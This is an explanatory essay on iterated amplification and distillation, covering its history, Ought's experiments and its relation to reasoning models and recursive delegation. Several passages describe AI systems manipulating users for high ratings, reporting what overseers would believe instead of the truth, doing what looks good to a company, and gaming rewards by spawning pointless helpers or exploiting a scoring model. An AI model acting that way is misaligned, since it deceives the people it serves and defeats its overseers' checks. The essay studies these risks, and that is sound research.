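# Iterated amplification and distillation after reasoning models: revived or absorbed

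## What was iterated amplification, and what was it meant to guarantee?

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems that become much more capable than people and still try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in essays from 2016 onwards and in a 2018 paper at OpenAI. It alternates between amplification, which gets better answers from a system by spending more effort on each one, for instance by letting a person consult many copies of a model, and distillation, which trains a model to give those better answers without the extra effort. The new model then serves as the assistant in the next round of amplification. Christiano hoped that if neither step stopped the system from trying to do what people want, repeating them any number of times wouldn't either.

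Reasoning models go through a cycle much like this one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or intermediate text, before it answers. Longer chains take more test-time compute, which is computation used when the model answers rather than during training. A model can also use test-time compute to make several attempts in parallel and choose among them. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports a case in which a model with 1 billion parameters and enough test-time compute outscored a model with 405 billion on mathematics benchmarks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from test-time compute and from training after the initial stage, rather than from larger models alone.

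Much of that later training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several candidate solutions to a problem, a verifier checks each one, and training makes accepted solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. *ReSyn* (2026) writes the reward for a candidate a as r = V(a), which is 1 if the verifier V accepts it and 0 if not. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for programs and exact-match answers in mathematics as its standard examples. A verifier can also be a proof checker or a second model acting as judge.

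### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is some way of evaluating what the system does. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can supply it for a game of Go by checking who won. A person can supply it for labelling photographs or driving well, by showing the system what to do or judging its attempts. A person can do neither for tasks such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because there is too much for one mind to take in. Waiting for the results hardly helps, because a transit system's quality shows over many years, and learning from data points that arrive ten years late is very slow.

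Developers who lack the right training signal tend to use an easier one that correlates with it, and the three authors saw a danger in this. For example, reported user satisfaction is a fair proxy for long-term benefit as long as no system is being optimised for it. But a system trained hard enough to maximise it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

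Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. A system that copies human experts stays within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits its ability. One that pursues a broad goal by trial and error can find strategies no human knows. But the goal people write down will only approximate what they care about, and even an almost correct goal could be disastrous when a capable system optimises it fully. IDA was an attempt to exceed the limits of imitation without having to write the goal down.

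Iterated amplification depends on two assumptions about people, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) set out for a general audience. People must be able to break a piece of the task into clearly smaller parts, and to do the smallest parts themselves. For example, nobody can defend a whole network alone, but a person can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between the two, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If these assumptions hold throughout the task, human training signals on the small parts add up to a training signal on the whole.

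### The loop

Cotra's version of the algorithm has a person H, a sequence of models A[0], A[1], A[2] and so on, and two procedures.

1. H trains a starting model A[0] to do the task as H would, by imitation or a similarly narrow method.
2. H takes on harder cases with many copies of A[0] as assistants, along with aids such as external memory. Amplify(H, A[0]) stands for this whole team.
3. Training produces a single fast model that reproduces the team's results: A[1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[0])).
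4. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], and the next model learns from that stronger team. In general, A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The overseer's judgement supplies the training signal. At first the overseer is H alone, and after that it is H working with the current assistants. In Cotra's running example of a superhuman personal assistant, H asks one copy of A[0] to find a time for the client's team meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the budget, then combines their results. The team is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than either H or A[0] could alone.

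Distillation in industry today mostly transfers ability from a large teacher model to a smaller student. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, since a better teacher has to exist already. IDA avoids this limit by building the teacher out of the student. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Chi Nguyen, 2020) describes a system of ability X that rises to X + a through amplification and falls to X + a − d through distillation, so a round improves the system only if the gain a exceeds the loss d. Christiano and colleagues thought even a team of ten copies that did only 10 per cent better than one copy would give a useful signal, and the copies could work one after another if the task could not be split into parallel parts.

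Suppose a person can put ten subquestions to assistants, each assistant can put ten of its own to further assistants, and this repeats for three levels. The full tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 answers, and the finished model has to approximate the outcome of the whole tree in a single answer.

The loop never runs that tree. A[0] imitates one person working alone. H with ten copies of A[0] produces eleven answers, and A[1] learns to give their combined result in one step. When H then consults ten copies of A[1], each copy stands in for eleven answers, so A[2] learns from the equivalent of 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 answers, and A[3] from 1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111. Each round requires only eleven answers per question, plus the training. Real imitations are imperfect, but if each one were perfect, the model after n rounds would stand in for (10ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/9 answers.

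Christiano and colleagues saw the decomposition tree as a way to produce training data, and expected the trained model to learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They considered this a strength, because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it. But it also means that approving every split in the tree is not the same as inspecting what the trained model does.

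### HCH, the tree without end

With perfect imitation and an unlimited number of levels, the tree becomes what Christiano called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". His essay *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In the notation above, HCH = Amplify(H, HCH), so adding another layer of consultation changes nothing.

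Nobody can build HCH, but it served as a definition. Christiano called it the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems. IDA's models were supposed to approximate HCH, so whether IDA could work depended partly on whether HCH itself would be wise and capable.

Readers of the essay questioned the recursion. If Hugh simply passes each question on, an infinite chain of Hughs does no work. The recursion ends only if Hugh answers what he can and passes on smaller questions. A commenter also pointed out that many different machines might satisfy the definition, including one that returns a message that brainwashes its reader into returning the same message. Christiano agreed that the definition does not pick out a single machine unless the chain of questions ends, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

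The same discussion produced a rare estimate of HCH's power. If each person has one day and can make ten queries, a tree with ten levels takes 1,111,111,111 working days, or about three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers to earlier work, though he conceded that most people were less optimistic. His questioner replied that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. No individual in the tree has time to learn the subject, so the understanding would have to exist in the pattern of questions and answers. The central question is whether hard thinking still works when it is divided this way, which is an empirical question about people.

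Christiano saw another difficulty. If the people in the tree are more guarded, the system is more likely to keep reflecting their interests, but it will be able to do less.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles with known solutions. The model had to apply a permutation of 64 elements many times, evaluate a variable at the end of a chain of assignments, sum a function over all inputs matching a wildcard pattern, find the distance between two points in a directed graph, and find which tree in a forest a point belongs to.

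The permutation puzzle shows how a decomposition works. Suppose the question is where element x lands after 13 applications of the permutation. The overseer asks where x lands after six applications, then where the resulting element lands after another six, and looks up the last step. Copies of the model answer the two six-step questions, and the lookup is always correct.

A hard-coded algorithm, rather than a person, played H and supplied the decompositions. A second model, H′, learned to predict H's choices so that H was needed less often. Four processes ran at the same time. H answered sampled questions with the help of the model X, and the program recorded every step. H′ trained on those records. H′ and X together answered many more questions, and X trained on the resulting question-answer pairs. At first X replied at random and its help was useless, so it could learn to answer only the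 questions that H could answer alone. Those answers made slightly harder questions solvable, and X then learned to answer those too. X's accuracy always stayed a little below that of H′ and X working together.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model the ordinary way, on correct answers. IDA learned the tasks almost as fast, using about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct examples. IDA never saw the correct answers to the full questions and needed between 6,000 calls to H (for the chain of assignments) and 24,000 (for distances in a graph). Learning to split a problem took far less data than learning to solve it from examples, and the researchers expected this to carry over to realistic tasks, though with much larger numbers.

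The experiments showed that the loop can be stable and reach the right answers when the model's only training target is a slightly better version of itself. That was a real result in 2018, since a model trained on a moving target might easily have failed to learn. But a program can split these puzzles cleanly, and the authors stated that their experiments gave no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's announcement described the idea as being "in its very early stages". The puzzles also couldn't test alignment, because computing permutations involves no user to mislead and no human values to get wrong.

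IDA closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which search improves a model's choices and the model then learns to imitate the improved choices. The paper's abstract gives one difference, which is that IDA "uses no external reward function". In Go, the search works towards a win, which the rules define. In IDA, the standard for a good answer exists only in how the overseer splits questions and combines the answers. For a transit system, this includes deciding how much a shorter journey is worth and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to learn that standard in the same process that made it competent. IDA uses human decompositions because it has no outside measure of quality. With such a measure, they observed, the decompositions would be unnecessary, because an AI could search for whatever predictor scored best.

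### The safety argument

IDA aimed for intent alignment, a narrower goal than safe AI. In his comments on Nguyen's explainer, part of which he reviewed, Christiano describes this goal as a system that tries to do what its operator wants and never tries to do something catastrophic. Such a system can still make mistakes, such as painting a wall the wrong shade of blue or even contributing to a catastrophe. Christiano also wanted the result to be competitive, meaning as good as anything developers could get by applying machine learning directly, because a safe method that performed much worse would lose out to unsafe ones.

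The argument for alignment works by induction, and it has the form of a conditional. Suppose that:

- H is prudent enough to be worth following, and A[0] acts as H would;
- distillation preserves alignment, so that a fast model trained on an aligned overseer behaves as the overseer would have and acquires no aims of its own;
- amplification preserves alignment, so that a team built from calls to an aligned model is itself aligned;
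- at least some people, given enough time, memory and assistants, can go on extending their abilities without limit.

If these suppositions hold, A[0] is aligned, so the team built from it is aligned, and so A[1] is aligned. The same reasoning applies to every later model while ability keeps growing. Cotra described the last three suppositions as properties that seemed "necessary — though likely not sufficient", so alignment might not follow even if every supposition held.

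Amplification was considered trustworthy because each copy does only what a careful human assistant would do. But that doesn't determine how the team behaves. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, Alex Zhu describes a well-meaning group that wants to raise YouTube's revenue. Some members propose more views as a subgoal, others pursue it without knowing what it is for, and they end up counting every view three times.

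The risk of failure also grows with the number of answers. Suppose each of the 1,111 answers in the tree above has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the result. The tree then succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. To reduce this risk, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies' answers to the same question. With a majority vote among three copies, each answer fails about three times in 10,000 and the tree succeeds about 72 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help when an input misleads every copy, so he also proposed security amplification, which breaks information into pieces so small that no copy sees an input complex enough to corrupt it. This assumes that the corrupting inputs are rare and complex.

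Distillation was meant to start with imitation, but most of the assurance was to come from further training. Zhu called it a common misconception that IDA simply runs an aligned assistant for longer, imitates the result and repeats. In the further training, the amplified team rewards the new model for actions the team approves of, questions it about its reasons, and at random moments audits its thinking thoroughly, with a severe penalty for anything subversive. The reward is the team's own approval rather than an outside score. The audit can work only if the team is stronger than the model it examines, so each new model should be stronger than the last one but much weaker than the team that trains it. The audit also requires the model's explanations to match its actual reasoning, and Zhu wrote that there was no guarantee they would.

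The induction was supposed to preserve corrigibility, which Zhu defined as alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned, so that a model in doubt asks its overseer. Zhu accepted that alignment alone might be distorted over a hundred rounds of training, as a wish is when it passes through a hundred well-meaning delegates. Christiano's intuitions were that corrigibility had a simple core that would be easy to teach, and that a somewhat corrigible system would want to become more so, which would let errors shrink from round to round instead of growing. Zhu reported that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the entire agenda if either intuition was wrong.

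There were reasons to hope for all this, but nobody had proved it. Zhu listed whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which recorded his views in August 2019, Christiano was relatively optimistic about iterated amplification and put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better. Where Nguyen credited the agenda with arguing that repeated amplification and distillation could be very powerful, Christiano commented that he had not added much there and that others already had it covered. By his own account, then, his contribution was trying to make the process safe.

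### Five features

The name alone is too loose for a comparison with how developers train models now, since any procedure that improves a model on its own better outputs could claim it. The scheme as Christiano and his colleagues described it has five features:

1. The extra effort consists of calls to copies of the current model, each of which works on a part of the question.
2. The model trains on what the overseer endorses, and no reward from outside, such as a won game or a passed test, enters the process.
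3. Human judgement lies at the base. A person decides how to split a question and what makes an answer good, and models that take over this work learn it from that person. In the 2018 experiments a program stood in for the person.
4. A fast model learns to reproduce the result of the slow process, and the next round starts from that model.
5. An argument with stated premises connects the rounds: if amplification and distillation each preserve alignment, the last model is as aligned as the first. The 2018 experiments left this argument untested.

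## How did a safety proposal of 2018 become the name of a training method?

In the 2018 experiments, a program split up the problems, which left open whether people could do it. Ought, a non-profit that Christiano donated to and whose board he served on, took up that question. It used the term factored cognition for the general idea that a group can solve a hard problem even though each member sees only a small piece of it. The results were discouraging, and Christiano turned to other problems. A few years later, people started using the name IDA again, this time for work on language models, and mostly meant a way to make models more capable.

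### Ought's experiments

In the first test, from September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take some insight and a short program to solve. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle and then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen it before. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per puzzle might well have been enough for one person, though 15 of the 40 puzzles got five turns or fewer.

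Players spent much of each turn catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read what others had tried. The same person made most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody had time to find.

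Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and practice might have helped. Relay players also work in sequence, whereas IDA needs a tree in which people answer separate subquestions.

Ought's own experiments used trees of subtasks. At first, participants split a task, delegated the parts and assembled the answer, which Ought called factored generation. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the job of judging an answer. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, they would decide which of two proposed answers was better.

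Ought had good reasons for the switch. Checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it, and a model can train on judgments of better or worse even if it can't copy a demonstration exactly. Another reason was a major concession. If experts, or machine-learning systems trained end to end, could already produce good answers, Ought saw no point in rebuilding those answers out of small pieces. Decomposition was now used to check answers, whatever their source.

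In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a music review while reading at most 650 characters of text. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each went to a different judge, who also had to choose between two experts' replies. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method to work reliably. It had hoped that people would develop good questioning strategies as they played, but they didn't. These trees also became unmanageable. One ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people.

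In its next experiment, Ought kept the trees small and had an expert build each one in advance. The expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) analysed 49 of these trees. With subclaims included, the verdict was right for 34 of the 49 claims (69 per cent), while people who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

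The 69 per cent overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought had to choose two settings for turning individual judgements into a verdict and fitted them after seeing the data. Accuracy was 55 per cent with the median judgement and a pass mark of 75 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle". IDA also depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones, but the data didn't show whether trees with subclaims beat trees without them.

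Some of the errors suggest why. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were older, but the evidence was spread throughout the review and hard to fit into one short quotation.

Ought planned larger trees and longer texts. In a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the researcher Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update, because the results didn't seem very conclusive and he could find nothing more recent. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, now runs Elicit, a company that helps researchers synthesise evidence. His Foresight Institute profile, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, refers to Ought in the past tense.

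### Is splitting the problem the hard part?

Critics explained these results by arguing that splitting a problem well is the hard part, and that someone who can do it has already done much of the thinking. They pointed to companies, where a designer who can't program and a programmer who doesn't know what the designer wants tend to build something worse than one person with both skills would. This problem persists even though firms have had strong financial reasons to fix it.

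Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* acknowledges that some failures may go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole tree. One possible remedy is to let people in the tree ask questions about the record of its questions and answers. But they would then have to reason about a huge computation while each seeing only a small part of it, which is the kind of problem the tree was supposed to make manageable. Ought recognised that the remedy might work only for a system that already handled such problems well enough not to need it.

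A very large tree might also favour persuasive answers over correct ones, even if nobody in it intends any harm. A few people near the bottom might send up a claim that is alarming, convincing and false. Their superiors pass on whatever convinces them most, so the most convincing claims get furthest, and a bigger tree produces more claims to select from.

Defenders thought companies were a poor comparison. Employees compete for credit and promotion, whereas everyone in HCH is a copy of the same person, and labour in the tree is free. The critics answered that much of the trouble in companies comes from missing information, which shared goals don't supply. A person may not know how much trouble a favour will cause a colleague, however well the two get on. The defenders had a better reply. After the first round of the loop, the assistants in the tree are models trained on earlier trees, so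 they don't start from nothing as the relay players did.

Plenty of work splits well, as production lines show, and mathematics looks more promising than most subjects. But a safety method must meet a higher standard, because one important part that is hard to split can spoil the result. Ought's experiments used small groups with little training, so they couldn't show how common such parts are. IDA could in principle work even if no such group ever solved the hardest problem in a textbook. But the experiments made it hard to believe that ordinary people would quickly find good decompositions once somebody had set up the exercise.

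### Why Christiano's optimism faded

Christiano later recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought it plausible that something like IDA would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental ingredients. The OpenAI paper, which is the best-known statement of the method, came out that October, after he had lost some confidence in IDA. He explained that his views had changed more slowly since he moved to applied work in 2016, because he had spent less time on theory.

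IDA had trouble with learning from data. In Daniel Filan's interview with him (2021), Christiano gave the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which no one can work out by breaking the question into easier ones, since somebody has to go and look. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to fit its training data, stores many such facts in the weights. A large enough team of people could in principle read all the data and draw the same conclusions. But in IDA the trained model must also be able to do each subtask, and a model can know the tower's height without knowing how to find it out.

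Looking things up wouldn't solve this in general. A translation model's knowledge of one word may depend on thousands of sentences, none of which is enough on its own. Christiano worried that the intermediate conclusions in such a process are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to work out again for each question.

This threatens the safety argument as much as the model's ability. If ordinary training gives a model knowledge that the overseer's tree can't reach, the overseer is no longer stronger than the model and can't fully check what it judges. Developers could refuse to use that knowledge, but then their system would be less competitive than one trained in the ordinary way.

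Christiano's next idea, imitative generalisation, was meant to fill this gap. Gradient descent would search for the reference manual that led people to make the best predictions when they took it on trust. They could then use the manual to answer questions that had been out of reach. The weakness is that text holds much less than a network. Christiano imagined a network that simulates atoms using a billion numbers. A manual of that size would be very hard to search for, and a person who had it could locate the atoms but couldn't tell where the people were.

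In the interview, Christiano said he had gone from writing code to staring at whiteboards. By then he was at the Alignment Research Center, working on that mismatch. A model may represent the world in concepts very unlike ours. If training rewards it for describing the world in our terms, it may learn to report what a person would believe, which isn't always what the model has reason to think is true.

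Christiano denied that he had returned to theory because he now thought the algorithms weren't ready, and said that he could always tell a story about how IDA might fail. At least one critic, however, read his return as a verdict on Ought's experiments. Christiano told Filan that he was still interested in part of the original aim, a gradual process in which AI systems help people evaluate harder and harder answers, and those evaluations train better systems.

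### The parts that stayed in use

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano, 2021) describes how OpenAI tried one such process on books. The researchers cut each book into passages short enough for a version of GPT-3 to read. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until one summary was left. At each step, people wrote example summaries or picked which of two they preferred, and the model trained on this feedback. People needed to read only the text for that step, so nobody had to read a whole novel to supervise its summary.

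The team had people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate the finished summaries out of seven. About 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six, roughly the level of an average human summary, and about 15 per cent scored five. Its summaries often read like lists of events. The model had to decide what to keep from an early scene without seeing the ending, which can show why that scene matters. Judges of the Ebert reviews had run into much the same problem.

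The project used people's judgements of small pieces to supervise summaries of books they had not read in full, which was close to Christiano's central idea. But a fixed procedure split up the task, and summarising is unusually easy to split up. The researchers also did not take the next step in IDA, which would have been to train a fast model to summarise a book in one go and then build on that model.

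Ought's founders kept a different part of the proposal. They came to favour process supervision, which means judging the steps of a system's reasoning instead of only its final answer, and designed Elicit around it. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, they still argued for reasoning that people can inspect.

### The name returns

In 2022, as researchers began training language models on conclusions the models had reached by reasoning, a commenter on an AI safety forum pointed out that this resembled IDA. Someone who thinks of a language model as simulating a person can see this training as asking simulated people to think a problem over and then training a new model on what they decide. The commenter added that sceptics could now look for failures of ability or alignment in actual systems.

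The philosopher Toby Ord described the loop as a possible form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly raise their own ability, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The paper considers what would happen if companies used much more test-time compute, and whether they would use it to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. For training, Ord suggested, a company could amplify a model such as GPT-4o with a great deal of hidden reasoning, train a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the process.

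Ord's precedent was AlphaGo Zero, which after 40 days of such training had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, roughly the level of a professional. Ord didn't claim that language models would follow the same path, and he listed several ways the process could stall. He treated IDA as a concern for regulators, and wanted governments to require companies to disclose their models' current capabilities, because a company could improve its models a great deal this way before anyone outside noticed. He acknowledged that Christiano's version came from work on AI safety, but his own loop has no overseer whose judgement keeps the model aligned.

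Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its entry for March 2027, IDA is one of the breakthroughs that give a fictional company, OpenBrain, an AI system that programs better than any human. Amplification means letting the system think for longer, use tools or consult other AIs, then keeping only the best results. Distillation uses reinforcement learning to train the model to produce such results immediately. In the scenario, early versions of this already work on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and the method spreads to other tasks once models become good enough at judging the quality of work.

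In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team starts work on the new system in April, the month after the breakthrough, using techniques other than IDA. It ends up with a model that does what looks good to the company instead of what is good, which is the failure Christiano designed IDA to prevent. The scenario uses IDA to make the system more capable and treats alignment as a separate job for the safety team.

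Deep Cogito, a start-up in San Francisco, used the name for actual products. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, which the company had built from existing open models in about 75 days. The announcement described IDA as "a scalable and efficient alignment strategy" for general superintelligence. For amplification, the company used methods such as chains of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. It then trained the model to internalise the results of the extra computation. The company said it applied this to all kinds of task, including ones without an automatic check.

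Deep Cogito published benchmark scores with the release. Its 70-billion-parameter model beat rivals of its size on most of the standard tests and outscored Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout. The company reported no test of whether its models were honest, whether they deferred to people, or whether good behaviour survived a round of training. The scores are evidence that the training worked, but they can't support describing it as an alignment strategy.

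The company also wanted the loop because it thought the overseer limited how intelligent a model could become. It offered IDA as a way past that limit, whereas Christiano saw the overseer as the safeguard.

### Did reasoning models descend from IDA?

Ord took the terms "amplification" and "distillation" from Christiano, and *AI 2027* reproduces Ord's diagram. The technique is harder to trace than the name because IDA was not its only source. According to Forethought, the AlphaGo Zero team, Thomas Anthony and colleagues, and Christiano discovered the loop independently, and Ord dates all three versions to 2017. Anthony's group called theirs expert iteration. Christiano's 2018 paper cites the other two.

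Where developers have published their methods, the citations point to expert iteration rather than IDA. Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman (2022) introduced *STaR*, an influential early method for training a language model on its own successful reasoning, and named expert iteration as an inspiration. DeepSeek's first report on its reasoning model R1, from January 2025, discusses AlphaGo and AlphaZero when describing a search method that the team tried without success, and cites nothing on IDA. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with performance charts but no full account of the training, so there are no citations to examine.

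A direct influence would also be most plausible at OpenAI. Christiano ran its language-model alignment team, and his successor, Jan Leike, had proposed a related scheme at DeepMind. Jeff Wu helped Ought train GPT-2 for its experiments, Long Ouyang advised on them, and both later co-wrote the paper on book summaries. Some OpenAI employees played in the relay. People at OpenAI therefore knew the idea well, but they also knew AlphaGo Zero, another possible source, and Christiano had left more than three years before o1 appeared.

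*STaR* shows that personal connections prove little about a method's origins. Noah Goodman, one of its creators, had earlier written an online textbook with Stuhlmüller, who went on to co-found Ought. Without the paper's own statement about expert iteration, that collaboration might have made *STaR* look like a descendant of IDA.

The loop alone can't show whether a method came from IDA or expert iteration, since both use it. A feature that only IDA explains, such as relying on people's judgement instead of an outside reward, would be stronger evidence. *STaR* and R1 relied on known answers or automatic checks for much of their training, as one would expect from expert iteration. Only OpenAI can say which of the two o1 drew on.

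## Is letting a model think for longer a form of amplification?

Letting a model think for longer is amplification in the broad sense, since the model gives better answers while its weights stay the same. But in IDA, copies of the model would each answer a separate, smaller question, so that someone could check one answer without following the whole argument. Most reasoning models instead use their extra computation for one long chain of thought. Only systems in which a model delegates work to copies of itself come close to an HCH tree.

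### Chains, samples and searches

With a single chain, the model writes thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) and gives one answer. Developers offer this as an effort setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that raising the setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens.

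Each step in the chain can draw on everything the model has written so far, so the model doesn't have to catch up on earlier work as Ought's relay players did, which slowed them down. But a step is hard to check on its own, because it may depend on a remark several pages earlier. A model may well divide a problem into parts within its chain, as people do on scratch paper, but no fresh reader looks at the parts, whereas in an HCH tree each person sees one question and sends back one answer.

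A longer chain of thought doesn't help unless the model can use it. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One model solved 77.8 per cent of the problems whether the word was added once, twice or not at all, and it kept its previous answer about 98 per cent of the time. Another model, asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, corrected its mistake after one "Wait" and made it again after the next. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write longer chains during reinforcement learning, and its scores rose as the chains grew. In IDA, the person in charge of the team was supposed to turn extra calls into better answers, whereas a reasoning model has to learn in training to use the extra length.

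Another method is to give the model the same question many times and choose among the complete answers by a vote or with a verifier. Each attempt is independent and tackles the whole question, so this resembles Christiano's reliability amplification without the surrounding tree of subquestions. Its value depends heavily on the selection method. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average. A batch of 1,000 attempts will contain at least one correct solution about 63 per cent of the time. When it does, a proof checker will find the solution, but a majority vote will almost certainly discard it.

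Search over steps makes the choice before any solution is complete. The model proposes several ways to begin, a second model scores them, and the program extends only the most promising, repeating this until it has one complete solution. This differs from Ought's factored evaluation, which also evaluates small pieces of reasoning, because the pieces here are successive steps in one argument and don't have answers of their own.

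The scoring model can also be a weak point. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, first trained theirs on a public set of human labels, but just drawing many samples and keeping the top-scoring one was enough to exploit it. They then replaced the human labels with estimates of how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer, made by having the model finish the solution from that step many times. The best method depended on the question. Revising one answer repeatedly tended to work better on easier questions, while harder ones needed fresh attempts or a search. Matching the method to the difficulty made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as drawing samples and keeping the best.

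### Delegation

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model writes a program that cuts a long text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the results, instead of reading the text directly. When several levels are allowed, the called models can call other models in turn. On one benchmark, which requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text, GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write programs but not call other models, 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three.

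Deeper trees beat shallower ones here, which Ought's data had never shown. However, the benchmark has only 20 questions, the helpers were the smaller GPT-5-mini rather than copies of GPT-5, and programming alone accounted for more than half of the gain. With a weaker main model, going from one level to three lowered the score on three of four benchmarks, because helpers made errors in their code and passed the failures up the tree. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, also found that deeper recursion reduced accuracy. In one run, a model spent more than 12 minutes printing derivations and never gave the answer in the required format.

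Zhang and colleagues also tested delegation on problems made of interdependent parts. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent, but the effect varied by subject. Chess rose from 36.6 to 93 per cent, while mathematics fell from 26 to 5.6 and computer science from 40.4 to 11. When the researchers added hints on how to divide up the problems, mathematics recovered to 32 and computer science to 46. These scores support Ought's critics, who had argued that finding a good decomposition is the hard part. The scores also suggest that a person may only need to give general advice, rather than split every question by hand.

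A model can learn to split problems too. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hand tasks to copies of itself, which could do the same. Each copy earned a reward for completing its own task and, in some runs, a bonus for the share of its helpers that succeeded. When the researchers instead based the bonus on the number of successful helpers, the model launched many helpers on easy, pointless tasks, and its success rate collapsed.

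In their main test, which used no bonus, they trained the model on a crafting game in which each item requires other items, four to six levels deep. On tasks seven to nine levels deep, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a model trained to work alone. But the game is designed to split perfectly into subtasks, like the puzzles of 2018. On 50 web research questions, the gap was smaller, at 40 per cent against 24. Delegation also took about 18 times as long on the questions both models could solve, because each subquestion usually depended on the answer to the one before.

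Deep trees also have theoretical support. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that if a model can call itself on a subtask and keep only the answer, the working memory for each call, beyond the question itself, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the computation. Squaring the number of steps therefore only doubles the memory. This answers part of the old objection that nobody in an HCH tree has time to learn calculus, since a tree of workers can carry out a computation that none of them could hold in mind. But the tree may have to be exponentially deep, and the proof concerns what a suitably constructed network could compute, not whether trained models or people can find the right subtasks.

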